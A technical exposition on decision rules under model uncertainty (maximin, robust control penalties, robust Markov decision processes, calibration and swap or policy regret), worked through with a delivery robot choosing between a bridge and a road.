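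For the robot, this rule agrees with maximin if C allows every value of q in the range. The two can differ when the designer has further information. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) describes an intermediate approach in which a person gives only upper and lower limits for some probabilities. Choosing by the worst case within those limits is called Γ-maximin (*Econometrics For Decision Making*, 2019). Suppose the designer is at least 60% sure that q is no higher than 0.1. In the worst case, q is 0.1 with probability 0.6 and 0.3 with probability 0.4. Its mean is then 0.18 and the bridge takes 19 minutes, so the robot crosses.

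### An opponent who pays for departures

A range has a sharp edge, so maximin gives q = 0.3 full weight and q = 0.31 none. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a smoother rule from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to tolerate errors in their models. The designer starts from a reference model q₀ and imagines an opponent who can replace it with any other model p but pays for the difference. The designer chooses the action f with the largest value of

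min over p of {E_p[u(f)] + λ R(p‖q₀)}.

Here R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, and λ sets how heavily the opponent is penalized for it. If λ is very high, the penalty keeps the opponent at the reference model, and the rule becomes ordinary expected utility. A low λ expresses more distrust of the reference model.

Suppose the bridge's reference value is 0.1. If λ is 50 minutes, the opponent does best by raising q to about 0.23, which lengthens the average trip to 21.6 minutes. Subtracting the opponent's penalty of 3.7 minutes gives the bridge a score of 17.9 minutes, so the robot crosses. If λ is 30 minutes, the opponent raises q to 0.37, the score is 20.7 minutes and the robot takes the road. The robot switches from the bridge to the road when λ falls below about 33 minutes.

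The designer can judge λ by asking whether the opponent's model is plausible. The cautious driver's log of 10 crossings is consistent with a q as high as 0.39, so 0.23 is plausible. With 10 closures in 100 crossings, 0.23 would be very unlikely, and the designer would need another reason to choose a λ of 50, such as a possible change in the bridge.

In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent distinguish this distrust of a model from doubt about which model in a family is right. The robot's designer may not know q, and may also suspect that closures don't follow any fixed probability. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) give axioms for a rule that covers both doubts. The opponent first picks the worst model in the designer's set, then incurs a penalty for moving away from it. If the set runs from 0.05 to 0.3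 and λ is 50, the opponent starts at 0.3 and moves to 0.54, which raises the bridge's score from 25 minutes to 30.8.

### Objections to the worst case and to regret

A common objection to maximin is that the least plausible model in the set can determine the choice. In the sensor example, q reaches 0.3 only if the bridge was closed on every silent morning, yet the robot acts as if this had happened. Suppose q were below 0.2 in every model, and a far-fetched model with q = 0.21 were then added. Maximin would send the robot by road, even if q were near 0.05 in all the other models.

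*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards that can both use the same set of models. A choice is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every model. It is subjectively rational if its worst-case expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's worst case. Taking the road meets only the subjective standard, so a defender of maximin can accept that the evidence doesn't prove the road better and still prefer it out of caution.

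Other rules give the worst case less weight. Ellsberg observed that people facing unclear odds act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they don't expect the worst. His rule takes a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case, with the weight on the estimate set by the person's confidence in it. With an estimate of 15 minutes and a worst case of 25, the robot crosses if that weight is above one half.

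Minimax regret has a different problem, because regret depends on which options are available. Suppose a ferry starts running, with more sailings when the bridge is often closed. It takes 36 minutes when q is 0.05 and 16 when q is 0.3, and its time falls steadily in between. The bridge's largest regret is now 25 − 16 = 9 minutes, the road's is still 7.5 and the ferry's is 23.5. Adding the ferry therefore makes the robot switch from the bridge to the road, even though it doesn't take the ferry. Under expected utility or maximin, adding an option can't reverse the order of the others. One possible defence is that the ferry really does increase what the robot could lose by taking the bridge, since a faster way across now exists when q is high. This explains the new regret figures, but not why they should decide between the bridge and the road.

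### Plans that change when news arrives

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that Ellsberg's choices seem reasonable only when no further information arrives. Suppose a yellow ball from his first urn always pays $100. If the ball isn't yellow, the bettor learns this and then bets on red or black. Beforehand, the best plan is to bet on black, since "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3. But once yellow is ruled out, the probability of red is between 1/3 and 1, and that of black is between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the bettor switches to red.

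A bettor who foresees this change of mind expects to end up with a bet on "red or yellow", whose worst-case probability of winning is only 1/3. Betting on black without learning whether the ball is yellow would be better, so this bettor would refuse free information.

If the bettor instead resolves to carry out the original plan, a fee paid in the past can change the choice. Suppose a yellow ball pays $100 only if the bettor has paid a fee beforehand. Someone who paid the fee planned to bet on black, and someone who didn't planned to bet on red, as in Ellsberg's two pairs of bets. Once they learn that the ball isn't yellow, both face the same choice with the same prizes, but they choose differently because one of them paid a fee that can't be recovered. Economists usually treat this as a mistake, the sunk-cost fallacy.

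Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that each of these patterns is a reasonable result of giving up one property of Savage's theory. A theory can fully have any two of these three properties: freedom to represent every attitude to unclear odds, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that people will carry out. He argues that the bettor who refuses information does value it, but values commitment more. If the bettor could commit to black in advance, learning about yellow would do no harm.

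Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's remedy limits which attitudes can be represented. They enlarge the set of models so that the worst case at each stage is consistent with the worst case for the whole plan. For the urn, the enlarged set combines every possible probability of yellow with every possible probability of red once yellow is excluded. It therefore includes an urn with only red balls, although everyone knows that two thirds of the balls aren't red. The worst-case probability of "black or yellow" falls to 0, so the bettor plans from the start to bet on red and sticks to that plan. Most of Ellsberg's subjects made the opposite choice. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, add that combining this method with distrust of the models themselves can lead to a degenerate decision problem.

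### A probability for every shift

A Bayesian avoids these reversals by updating a single prior with Bayes' rule. The same approach works for environment shift, as in Ceriscioli and Mohan's planning method. The robot can then account for an unlikely disaster without treating it as certain.

Those who prefer sets of models reply that the data often provide no basis for this prior. The sensor log is as consistent with expecting q to be 0.1 as with expecting it to be 0.22, yet designers with these two expectations build robots that take different routes. Each prior gives a definite recommendation, but that recommendation depends on an opinion about the silent mornings. Manski calls such unsupported precision "incredible certitude". A Bayesian can answer that the limits of a set are often matters of opinion too.

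Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer another explanation of Ellsberg's choices. In everyday life, someone who offers a bet on unclear odds may have arranged those odds to win, so people learn to avoid such bets. They then apply the habit to an urn that nobody has rigged. On this view, caution about unclear odds is sensible when an opponent can influence them, as when a robot's competitor can close the bridge, but a mistake when the robot faces only storms and repairs. But a designer can't use this argument to decide what probability to give an unfamiliar repair.

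### Who chooses the set

None of these rules determines which models to consider. In Manski's account, the decision maker has to specify the set of models, using the available data and assumptions that seem credible. Stronger assumptions give a narrower set but are harder to believe, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility.

A designer can therefore look for the weakest assumption that settles the choice. The bridge is the better route if it was closed on fewer than 60% of the silent mornings, since 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.2. The sensor reported a closure on about 7% of the mornings when it was working, so the road is better only if the closure rate was more than nine times as high on silent mornings. If the designer can justify assuming that the rate was lower than that, all four rules select the bridge.

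Every guarantee depends on the true model being in the set. Minimax regret limits the crossing robot's regret to 5 minutes only if q is at most 0.3. The log covers past mornings, and if new repairs raise q to 0.5, the bridge takes 35 minutes and the regret is 15. The road's guarantee of 20 minutes likewise holds only if the road never floods. Manski describes the set as a list of "known unknowns", which leaves out possibilities that nobody has thought of. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues question the assumption that the correct model is on the list.

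Hansen and Sargent's penalty protects against models near those on the list, but not against outcomes that the reference model treats as impossible, because the penalty for those is infinite. If every model allows only trips of 10 or 60 minutes, the imagined opponent can never make the bridge collapse and strand the robot for three hours, however low the designer sets λ.

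## What does planning for the worst case guarantee, and at what cost?

The maximin rule, which judges each option by its worst case, takes only a little arithmetic when the delivery robot has a single trip to plan. In a longer task, each action affects later situations, and the environment can differ from the model at every step. Robust Markov decision processes extend the rule to such tasks. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which depend only on the current state and action. In the robust version, the designer defines an uncertainty set of all models within a chosen distance, the radius, of the learned model. The planner then seeks the policy with the highest return under the worst model in the set. Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973, and two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, developed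 the planning methods that most later work builds on.

### A floor under the return

Let V(π, P) be the return of policy π when the transition probabilities are P. The robust value of π over the uncertainty set U is

V(π, U) = min over P in U of V(π, P).

If the deployment environment P′ is in U, then V(π, P′) ≥ V(π, U), because the smallest return across U can't exceed the return in any one of its environments. The guarantee doesn't require probabilities for the environments, and it holds regardless of why the environment changed. It doesn't apply if P′ is outside U.

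The floor applies to the return, not to regret. Suppose the set allows any closure probability q between 0 and 0.3, so the robot takes the road. If q is really 0, the robot's regret for not taking the bridge is 10 minutes.

The set is centred on the learned model, not on the true training environment, so its radius has to cover the learning error as well as the shift.

### One step of worst-case planning

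*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) treats worst-case planning as a game between the planner and an imagined opponent who picks the transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, so the next state is worth 9 on average. With a total variation (TV) radius of 0.2, the opponent can move up to 0.2 of the probability. The opponent does the most harm by moving the full 0.2 from the good state to the bad one, which changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 and lowers the average from 9 to 7.

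The planner repeats this calculation for every state s and action a:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′)V(s′).

Here U(s, a) is the set of allowed next-state probabilities, and V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over all actions. The planner starts every value at zero and updates them all repeatedly until they settle. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error after t rounds is at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, the largest possible value is 100, and 459 rounds bring the error below 1.

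The minimum looks expensive to compute when there are many possible next states. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a standard shortcut that replaces it with a search over a single number α. For a TV radius of σ, the worst-case average is the largest value of

Σ P(s′) min(V(s′), α) − σ(α − min V),

where P is now the learned model and α lies between the lowest and highest state values. In the example this is 0.9α − 0.2α = 0.7α, which reaches its maximum of 7 at α = 10.

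### Bad luck everywhere at once

This method lets the opponent choose the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. Theorists call the set of probabilities it can choose from rectangular, because the set is shaped like a box with one dimension for each pair of state and action. The separation lets the planner solve many small problems instead of one large one, but it makes the plan more pessimistic.

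Suppose the robot has to cross ten rivers, each with a bridge and a road like the original ones. Each bridge has a closure probability of 0.1, which a repair crew can raise to 0.3, but there is only one crew, so it affects at most one bridge. Taking all ten bridges therefore takes at most 9 × 15 + 25 = 160 minutes on average. A rectangular set allows repairs at every bridge at once, so the robot plans for an average of 25 minutes per bridge and takes the 20-minute road every time. Its trip takes 200 minutes, 40 more than the true worst-case average for the bridges.

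*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses geometry to explain the problem, comparing a box with the ball that fits inside it. The corners of the box represent environments in which everything changes by the maximum amount together, while the ball limits the total change. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, but a ball in ten dimensions fills only about 0.25% of its box. Volume doesn't measure probability or determine how much return a plan loses. But if an environment in a corner could arise only when many independent causes coincide, planning for it is usually too cautious.

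A less extreme version still lets the opponent choose separately in each state, but it must make one choice that covers all the actions in that state. Suppose a robot can take either of two bridges, each of which takes 10 minutes to cross when open and 60 when closed, and a crew will close one of them. If the crew can respond separately to each action, the robot has to assume that either bridge will take 60 minutes. If the crew must choose before the robot does, the robot can toss a coin and average 35 minutes.

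### The difficulty of linking the states

Dropping the separation between states makes planning much harder. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the uncertainty set contains only two models, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

An example with bridges shows how the proof works. Suppose the robot must cross six rivers, each with an upstream and a downstream bridge. In one kind of season all the upstream bridges are slow, and in the other all the downstream ones are. The slow bridges add delays of 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1 minutes, 10 in total. The robot doesn't know which season it is, but if it goes upstream at rivers whose delays add up to 5 and downstream at the rest, it loses at most 5 minutes in either season.

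To find the best plan, the robot has to divide the delays as evenly as possible. Dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard. With six rivers a computer can try all 64 plans, but the number doubles with each additional river. A rectangular set avoids this difficulty by letting the opponent slow down whichever bridge the robot chooses at each river. Every plan then appears to lose 10 minutes, so the calculation doesn't help the robot choose between them.

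Tossing a coin at each river would also limit the average loss to 5 minutes in either season. Li therefore constructed a different family of problems in which finding the best randomised policy is also NP-hard. He also gave an example of a policy that every small change makes worse, although a very different policy is better. Gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps, can get stuck at such a policy.

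Both results concern policies that choose actions using only the current state and time. A robot with memory could identify the season after the first river and avoid every later delay, so it would lose at most 3 minutes. But the storage that policies with memory need can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

With only two models, a planner can easily evaluate a given policy by calculating its return under each. For general sets of models that link the states, even evaluation is NP-hard. Kumar and colleagues found that the usual hardness proof doesn't apply when a single limit on the total change defines the set, as with the ball. In their method, the opponent first divides a fixed budget of change among the states and actions, which makes the problem rectangular again. Their algorithms evaluated policies much better than brute-force search did. This doesn't prove that all such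 problems are easy, and a planner still has to find a good policy to evaluate.

### Which changes each kind of set contains

The choice of distance determines which changes the opponent can make. Besides TV and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, researchers often use the chi-squared divergence, which is the sum of (P(s′) − P₀(s′))²/P₀(s′) over the possible next states, where P₀ is the model at the centre. Because of the division by P₀, adding probability to a rare outcome increases the divergence more than adding the same amount to a common one.

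A designer could choose the three radii to give the same worst case in the planning step above. A TV radius of 0.2, a chi-squared radius of 0.444 and a KL radius of 0.154 all let the opponent raise the probability of the bad state from 0.1 to 0.3. The table shows how far the opponent can raise that probability with the same radii when the model's estimate is below 0.1.

| Probability of the bad state in the model | Worst case, TV | Worst case, chi-squared | Worst case, KL |
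|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.01 | 0.210 | 0.076 | 0.104 |
| 0.001 | 0.201 | 0.022 | 0.051 |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |

The difference in the last row matters most in practice. Like Hansen and Sargent's penalty, chi-squared and KL sets exclude every outcome to which the model assigns zero probability, however large the radius. A TV set can include outcomes that never occurred in training. Some papers define TV sets to exclude such outcomes, but *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that the planning shortcut still works without that restriction.

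Including unseen outcomes can change the robot's route. Suppose the designer gives both routes a TV radius of 0.2 and treats a 60-minute trip as the worst outcome for either. The bridge's worst-case average is 25 minutes, as before. The road's is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 minutes, although no road trip has taken 60 minutes. The robot now takes the bridge. With a chi-squared or KL set, the road's worst-case average stays at 20 minutes and the robot takes the road. If the designer trusts the road more than the bridge, the road should have a smaller radius.

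A Wasserstein distance also accounts for how different the outcomes are, using a measure of distance between outcomes that the designer must choose. It multiplies each amount of probability moved by the distance it moves, adds the results, and takes the smallest total over all ways of turning one distribution into the other. Suppose the radius in the planning step is 0.2 and the bad state is 10 units from the good one. The opponent can then move only 0.02 of the probability, and the average falls from 9 to 8.8. If the states were one unit apart, it would fall to 7, as with TV. A Wasserstein set can therefore include unseen outcomes, but it allows much more probability to move to nearby ones, such as a crossing that takes 12 minutes instead of 10.

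An opponent can also remove outcomes. Suppose a closed bridge reopens each day with probability 0.1. A KL radius of 0.106 is enough for the opponent to reduce that probability to zero, so the bridge never reopens. Such changes are especially harmful when the goal is a high average reward over an unlimited time, because the environment may split into parts that the agent can't leave. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Si, 2025) therefore requires a sufficiently small radius for its guarantees on the amount of data needed.

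### Robustness can reduce or increase the data needed

Shi and colleagues compared the number of samples needed to learn an ordinary policy and a robust one. They assumed that the learner has a simulator and can sample the result of any action in any state. With S states and A actions, an ordinary policy whose value is within ε of the best requires about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. For a TV radius of σ, a robust policy requires about

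SA/((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ)ε²).

Here ε is the gap between the policy's robust value and the best possible robust value. Both formulas leave out constants and logarithms. When γ is 0.99 and the radius is 0.1, learning the robust policy takes about a tenth as many samples. At radii below 0.01, the two sample requirements are about the same. Shi and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no other method can do substantially better.

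The reason is that the robust value varies less from state to state. Let M be the robust value of the best state and m that of the worst. Wherever the agent is, the opponent can send it to the worst state with probability σ, so

M ≤ 1 + γ((1 − σ)M + σm).

Because m is not negative, rearranging this gives M − m ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)). With the same numbers, the difference is at most 9.2, while in an ordinary problem it can reach 100. An error in the estimated probabilities changes the average value of the next state in proportion to this difference, so the same error has less effect when the difference is smaller.

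The saving applies when the allowed error ε is a fixed absolute amount. An ε of 1 is 1% of a range of 100 but about 10% of a range of 10. If the designer instead wants the error to be a fixed share of the range, the formulas imply that the robust policy needs about ten times as many samples as the ordinary one.

With chi-squared sets of radius 1 and γ at 0.99, learning a robust policy requires about 100 times as many samples as learning an ordinary policy. At very large radii, the number of samples required grows in proportion to the radius.

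A chi-squared set doesn't reduce the range in the same way, because the opponent can't add new transitions. A state that always leads back to itself is still worth 100 if it always earns 1, and 0 if it always earns 0. The opponent can also magnify the model's errors about rare events. With a radius of 1, it can raise a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.0101, and a probability of 0.0002 to about 0.0143. An error of 0.0001 in the model therefore changes the worst-case probability by about 0.0042, or 42 times as much.

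### When training never shows the dangerous states

Many agents can't choose which states to sample. They have to reach each state by acting in the training environment, and some states that matter in deployment may never occur there. Lu and colleagues proved that learning a robust policy can be impossible in that case.

Their example can be adapted to the robot. In training, the road is always clear. In deployment, a flood may push the robot into a side street with probability up to 0.1. It then has to choose between two turnings, one of which leads back to the road with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. The robot has never seen the side street, so it can only guess. If getting back is worth 1, a wrong guess lowers the robust value by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. There are two possible environments, which differ in which turning is better. Whatever the robot does, its average regret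 relative to the policy with the best worst case is at least 0.02 per trip in one of them. More training doesn't reduce this regret, because no training trip reaches the side street.

A tiny chance of flooding in training hardly helps, because if the robot reaches the side street once in a million trips, it needs millions of trips to learn which turning is better. A developer with a simulator could instead place the robot in the side street and let it try both turnings.

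Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the worst state is worth zero whatever the agent does. A common case is a fail state, such as a crash that ends the task. With a TV set, the opponent sends the agent to the fail state, where no decision matters, so the agent doesn't need to learn how to act there. Beyond that, the opponent can only raise the probability of a next state already seen in training, by a factor of at most 1/(1 − σ).

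In the planning step with values of 10 and 0, for example, a radius of 0.2 gives a factor of 1.25, so the probability of the bad state rises from 0.1 to 0.125 and the average becomes 8.75. Multiplying by the 0.8 chance of avoiding the fail state gives 7, the same worst case as before. Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues' algorithm learns with a nearly optimal number of trips. They also applied it to a warehouse that faces changes in demand.

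Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, proved that the same impossibility arises with several agents. They point out that a designer can always add a fail state without changing the best ordinary policy. But this makes the robust problem more pessimistic. For example, if the two next states are worth 10 and 5, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the worst-case expected value within a total variation (TV) radius of 0.2 is 8.5. Adding a fail state worth 0 lowers it to 7.5.

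*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fail state with a limit on how much more often a state can occur in deployment than in training. For each policy, state and time, they divide the probability of being in that state at that time under the worst-case model by the same probability under the training environment. The largest ratio determines how difficult learning is. If a state occurs in one training trip in 10,000 but in one worst-case trip in ten, the largest ratio is at least 1,000.

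Their algorithm, ORBIT, works with TV, KL and chi-squared sets. Its total regret against the best robust policy grows with the square root of both this ratio and the number of trips. They proved that no algorithm can improve on either rate in the worst case. Because the ratio can be exponentially large, some of these problems remain impractical to solve.

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, report guarantees for chi-squared and KL sets that don't require a fail state or a limit on the ratio. For KL sets, the number of samples needed contains a factor of exp(2H²), where H is the number of steps. With three steps, this factor is about 66 million. For chi-squared sets, they report that the number of samples needed grows only as a power of H.

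The chi-squared result is hard to reconcile with a simple example. Suppose a robot's route to a dangerous ford passes 20 junctions, and at each one traffic has an even chance of diverting it for good onto a safe route. In training, the robot reaches the ford about once in a million trips. A chi-squared radius of 1 is just enough to turn an even chance into a certainty, so in the worst case the robot reaches the ford on every trip. There it must choose the safer of two tracks, and learning which one is safer takes about a million training trips. Each additional junction doubles that number, so it eventually exceeds any fixed power of H. The chi-squared guarantee therefore can't hold for every environment without a further condition, such as the limit used by He and colleagues.

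### Choosing the radius

According to Shi and colleagues, designers often pick the radius by hand. A radius that seems small for one step can be very large over a long task. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and a total variation (TV) uncertainty set lets the opponent send the agent to a permanent fail state.

| TV radius per step | Guaranteed return |
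|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 91.0 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 |

With a radius of 0.1, the guarantee has almost no practical value for a policy that would earn 100 if nothing changed.

A planner can use past changes to choose a radius. Suppose the bridge's closure rate has never moved by more than 0.15 in eight season-to-season changes. If the next change is exchangeable with the past ones, as in the calibration method for tool calls, a radius of 0.15 would be too small at most about one time in nine. New kinds of repair could make the past changes irrelevant.

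The designer may not need an exact radius. If only the bridge is uncertain and the model estimates q at 0.1, the robot takes the road at every TV radius above 0.1.

The cautious choice loses time when the environment stays the same. Taking the road loses 5 minutes per trip if q is still 0.1 and saves 5 if q rises to 0.3. If these are the only two possible values, taking the road improves the average only if q rises in more than half of the seasons. In the example with ten rivers, planning for repairs at every bridge loses 50 minutes per journey when there are no repairs.

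A penalty on the opponent can replace the fixed radius, as in Hansen and Sargent's rule. He et al. found that policies trained with penalties performed much like those trained with a fixed radius. For TV and KL, the penalised problem also has a direct formula, which makes training faster.

In their simulated problem with five states and five actions, the ordinary policy's performance fell sharply as the environment changed, while the robust policies were less sensitive. All the robust policies beat the ordinary one once the change exceeded 0.6. They also did better in most tests on Frozen Lake, a small grid game in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. Ghosh, Atia and Wang likewise report good results under large changes on Frozen Lake and a simple gambling problem.

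These problems are small enough to list every state in a table. For larger ones, *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) replaces the table with learned functions and proves regret bounds that depend on how complex those functions are. In continuous control, the closest evidence is that ROMBRL outperforms penalty-based planning on noisy simulated robots. But ROMBRL solves its worst-case problem only approximately, so the guaranteed minimum return doesn't apply to these robots.

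## Can regret be bounded against an adversary the model cannot describe?

A robust planner fixes its uncertainty set before deployment, and its guarantee holds only while the environment stays within that set. An agent that keeps learning can respond to what it observes, even when none of its models predicts the opponent's behavior. Learning theory offers regret guarantees for such agents, each with its own benchmark, but an agent can meet some of these benchmarks and still make slow deliveries.

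### Acting on calibrated forecasts

Suppose that each morning a forecaster gives the delivery robot a probability p that the bridge is closed. The forecasts are calibrated if the bridge is closed on 10% of the mornings with a forecast of 0.1, on 30% of those with a forecast of 0.3, and so on. The robot crosses the bridge when p is below 0.2 and otherwise takes the road.

Swap regret is the time the robot could have saved by replacing one action with another throughout, such as by taking the road on every morning when it actually crossed the bridge. It is measured against the best replacement rule in hindsight, with the closures unchanged. Foster and Vohra (1997) showed in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* that a player who acts on calibrated forecasts can't gain from any such rule.

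The proof is short. Let n_p be the number of mornings with forecast p, and let q_p be the share of them on which the bridge was closed. Replacing the bridge with the road on all the crossing mornings would have saved

Σ n_p(10 + 50q_p − 20) minutes,

where the sum covers all forecasts below 0.2. Calibration means that q_p = p, so each term equals n_p(50p − 10), which is negative. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the road mornings. With more than two routes, the robot picks the best one for p, which is then also the best one for q_p. If the forecasts are slightly off, each term changes by at most 50n_p|q_p − p|. An average calibration error of 0.01 therefore allows a swap regret of at most half a minute per trip.

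The robot also needs a fixed rule for ties. Suppose the forecast is 0.2 every morning and the bridge is closed every fifth morning. The forecasts are calibrated, but a robot that happened to cross on exactly those mornings would take 60 minutes each time.

### Calibration on any sequence

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who can randomise can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes. The proof makes no assumption about why the bridge closes. Without randomness, an adversary who knows the forecasting rule can close the bridge when the forecast probability of closure is below 0.5 and open it otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5. A forecaster who randomises between 0.49 and 0.51 avoids this, because the adversary has to choose before learning which number was drawn.

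Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, describe a proof by the game theorist Sergiu Hart. The proof starts with a forecaster who knows the probability that the adversary will close the bridge each morning and rounds it to the nearest of m evenly spaced values. Rounding adds an error of about 1/m per morning. Chance adds about √(m/T) per morning, because each value has only about T/m mornings to average over. The two errors balance when m is about T^(1/3), which gives a total error of order T^(2/3) over T mornings. The minimax theorem then implies that some randomised forecaster does equally well without knowing the adversary's probabilities.

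Ignoring constants, the average error after a million mornings is about 0.01. Dai and Fishelson reduced the exponent from 2/3 to about 0.66294, which lowers the average error only to 0.0095. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) reports a lower bound of order T^0.54389 on the total error, so no forecaster can get the average much below 0.0018.

### Errors that matter to a decision

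Calibration error counts every mistaken forecast, including those that don't affect any choice. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, instead proposed the calibration decision loss, which is the largest swap regret that the forecasts could cause in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1.

As with the fleet of robots, small errors change only the decisions that are close to a tie. If forecasts are spread evenly over almost the whole range from 0 to 1 and each is 0.05 too low, the average calibration error is 0.05, but the calibration decision loss is only about 0.0025. Hu and Wu found a forecasting method whose total calibration decision loss over T forecasts grows roughly as √T. No method can guarantee that rate for ordinary calibration error.

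An operator also needs to measure the loss from a limited record, which is difficult when forecasts have many decimal places, because each forecast may occur only once. A swap rule chosen in hindsight could then replace the response to every forecast with the right answer for that day. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a measured loss of at least 1/9, however long the record.

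The remedy is to round the forecasts before measuring the loss, with coarser rounding when the forecasts are worse. A decision maker who rounds the forecasts in the same way has a swap regret of at most four times the new measure. With T forecasts, the measure's sampling error shrinks as 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the best earlier measures with a comparable guarantee achieved T^(−1/3). For a million forecasts, these rates are 0.001 and 0.01, although the first leaves out the logarithmic factors, and the logarithm of a million is about 14. In experiments, the new measure had the smallest sampling variance in most settings. It also tracked swap regret when the best correction changed the order of the forecasts, where one of the main alternatives failed.

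### Forecasts with many possible outcomes

A robot might need the probabilities of d outcomes, such as which of 20 routes will be fastest. The number of possible forecasts grows rapidly with d. Foster and Vohra's method needs at least about (1/ε)^d rounds, up to a constant in the exponent, to reach an average error of ε. In *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret*, Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2026) analyse a method for which the number of rounds grows only as a power of d when ε is fixed. But that power is of order 1/ε², or about 100 for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

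Fishelson and colleagues also proved that when d is large, every method needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with some power of 1/ε. Their argument reverses the direction of the earlier proof. Calibrated forecasts would give low swap regret, so a known lower bound for swap regret also limits calibration. The exponent in their bound is a small constant times ε^(−1/6), and ε^(−1/6) is only about 2 when ε is 0.01. The result therefore rules out a fast general method but gives little information about how many rounds an everyday level of accuracy requires.

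The robot can avoid much of this burden because the swap-regret proof needs only two conditions. The average forecast on the crossing mornings must match the closure rate on those mornings, and likewise for the road mornings. Full calibration would require a condition for every possible forecast. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) uses the weaker property, called decision calibration, to serve many users with different goals. The method's requirements grow only polynomially with the number of dimensions when losses depend linearly on the outcome, but they again grow exponentially for general non-linear losses. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) reports a total swap regret of order √(Tk log T) for a user with k actions, leaving out factors that depend on the dimension.

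### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything useful about a particular day. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) compares two perfectly calibrated forecasts for a place where it rains every other day. One alternates between a 100% and a 0% chance of rain, and the other is always 50%.

If the bridge closes on alternate mornings, a robot with the first forecast crosses on the open mornings and takes the road on the others, averaging 15 minutes. A robot with the second forecast expects the bridge to take 35 minutes, so it always takes the road and averages 20. Neither robot has any swap regret. The second robot could do better only by telling the mornings apart, which a swap rule can't do when every forecast is the same.

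Foster and Hart therefore recommend the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, which is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. They also show how to improve the calibration of any forecast without losing the information it contains.

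### A saboteur at the bridge

Now suppose a saboteur closes the bridge only when the robot takes it, so the robot should always take the road. If it does, the bridge is open every day, and switching to it appears to save 10 minutes per trip. Swap regret includes this saving, even though the trip would take 60 minutes if the robot actually switched.

Calibration also becomes impossible. Foster and Vohra's adversary has to choose the outcome without seeing the forecast, but this saboteur sees the robot's route, which reveals whether the forecast was below 0.2. The saboteur closes the bridge after every forecast below 0.2 and leaves it open after all others, so every forecast is wrong by at least 0.2.

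A robot can also have no swap regret and still choose badly. Suppose a different saboteur leaves the bridge open, but after each crossing sets up roadworks that add 15 minutes to both routes the next day. A robot that always crosses takes 25 minutes per trip. The road would have taken 35 minutes on those days, so the robot has no swap regret. If it had always taken the road, there would have been no roadworks and each trip would have taken 20 minutes.

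Ordinary regret against the best fixed action has the same flaw, because it also holds the opponent's behaviour constant. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, observe that a learner may reduce this regret by "learning how to make its competitors look bad". The crossing robot does this by making the road slower. The paper defines policy regret, which compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by using the best fixed action throughout, with the opponent reacting to that action. The robot's policy regret is 25 − 20 = 5 minutes per trip.

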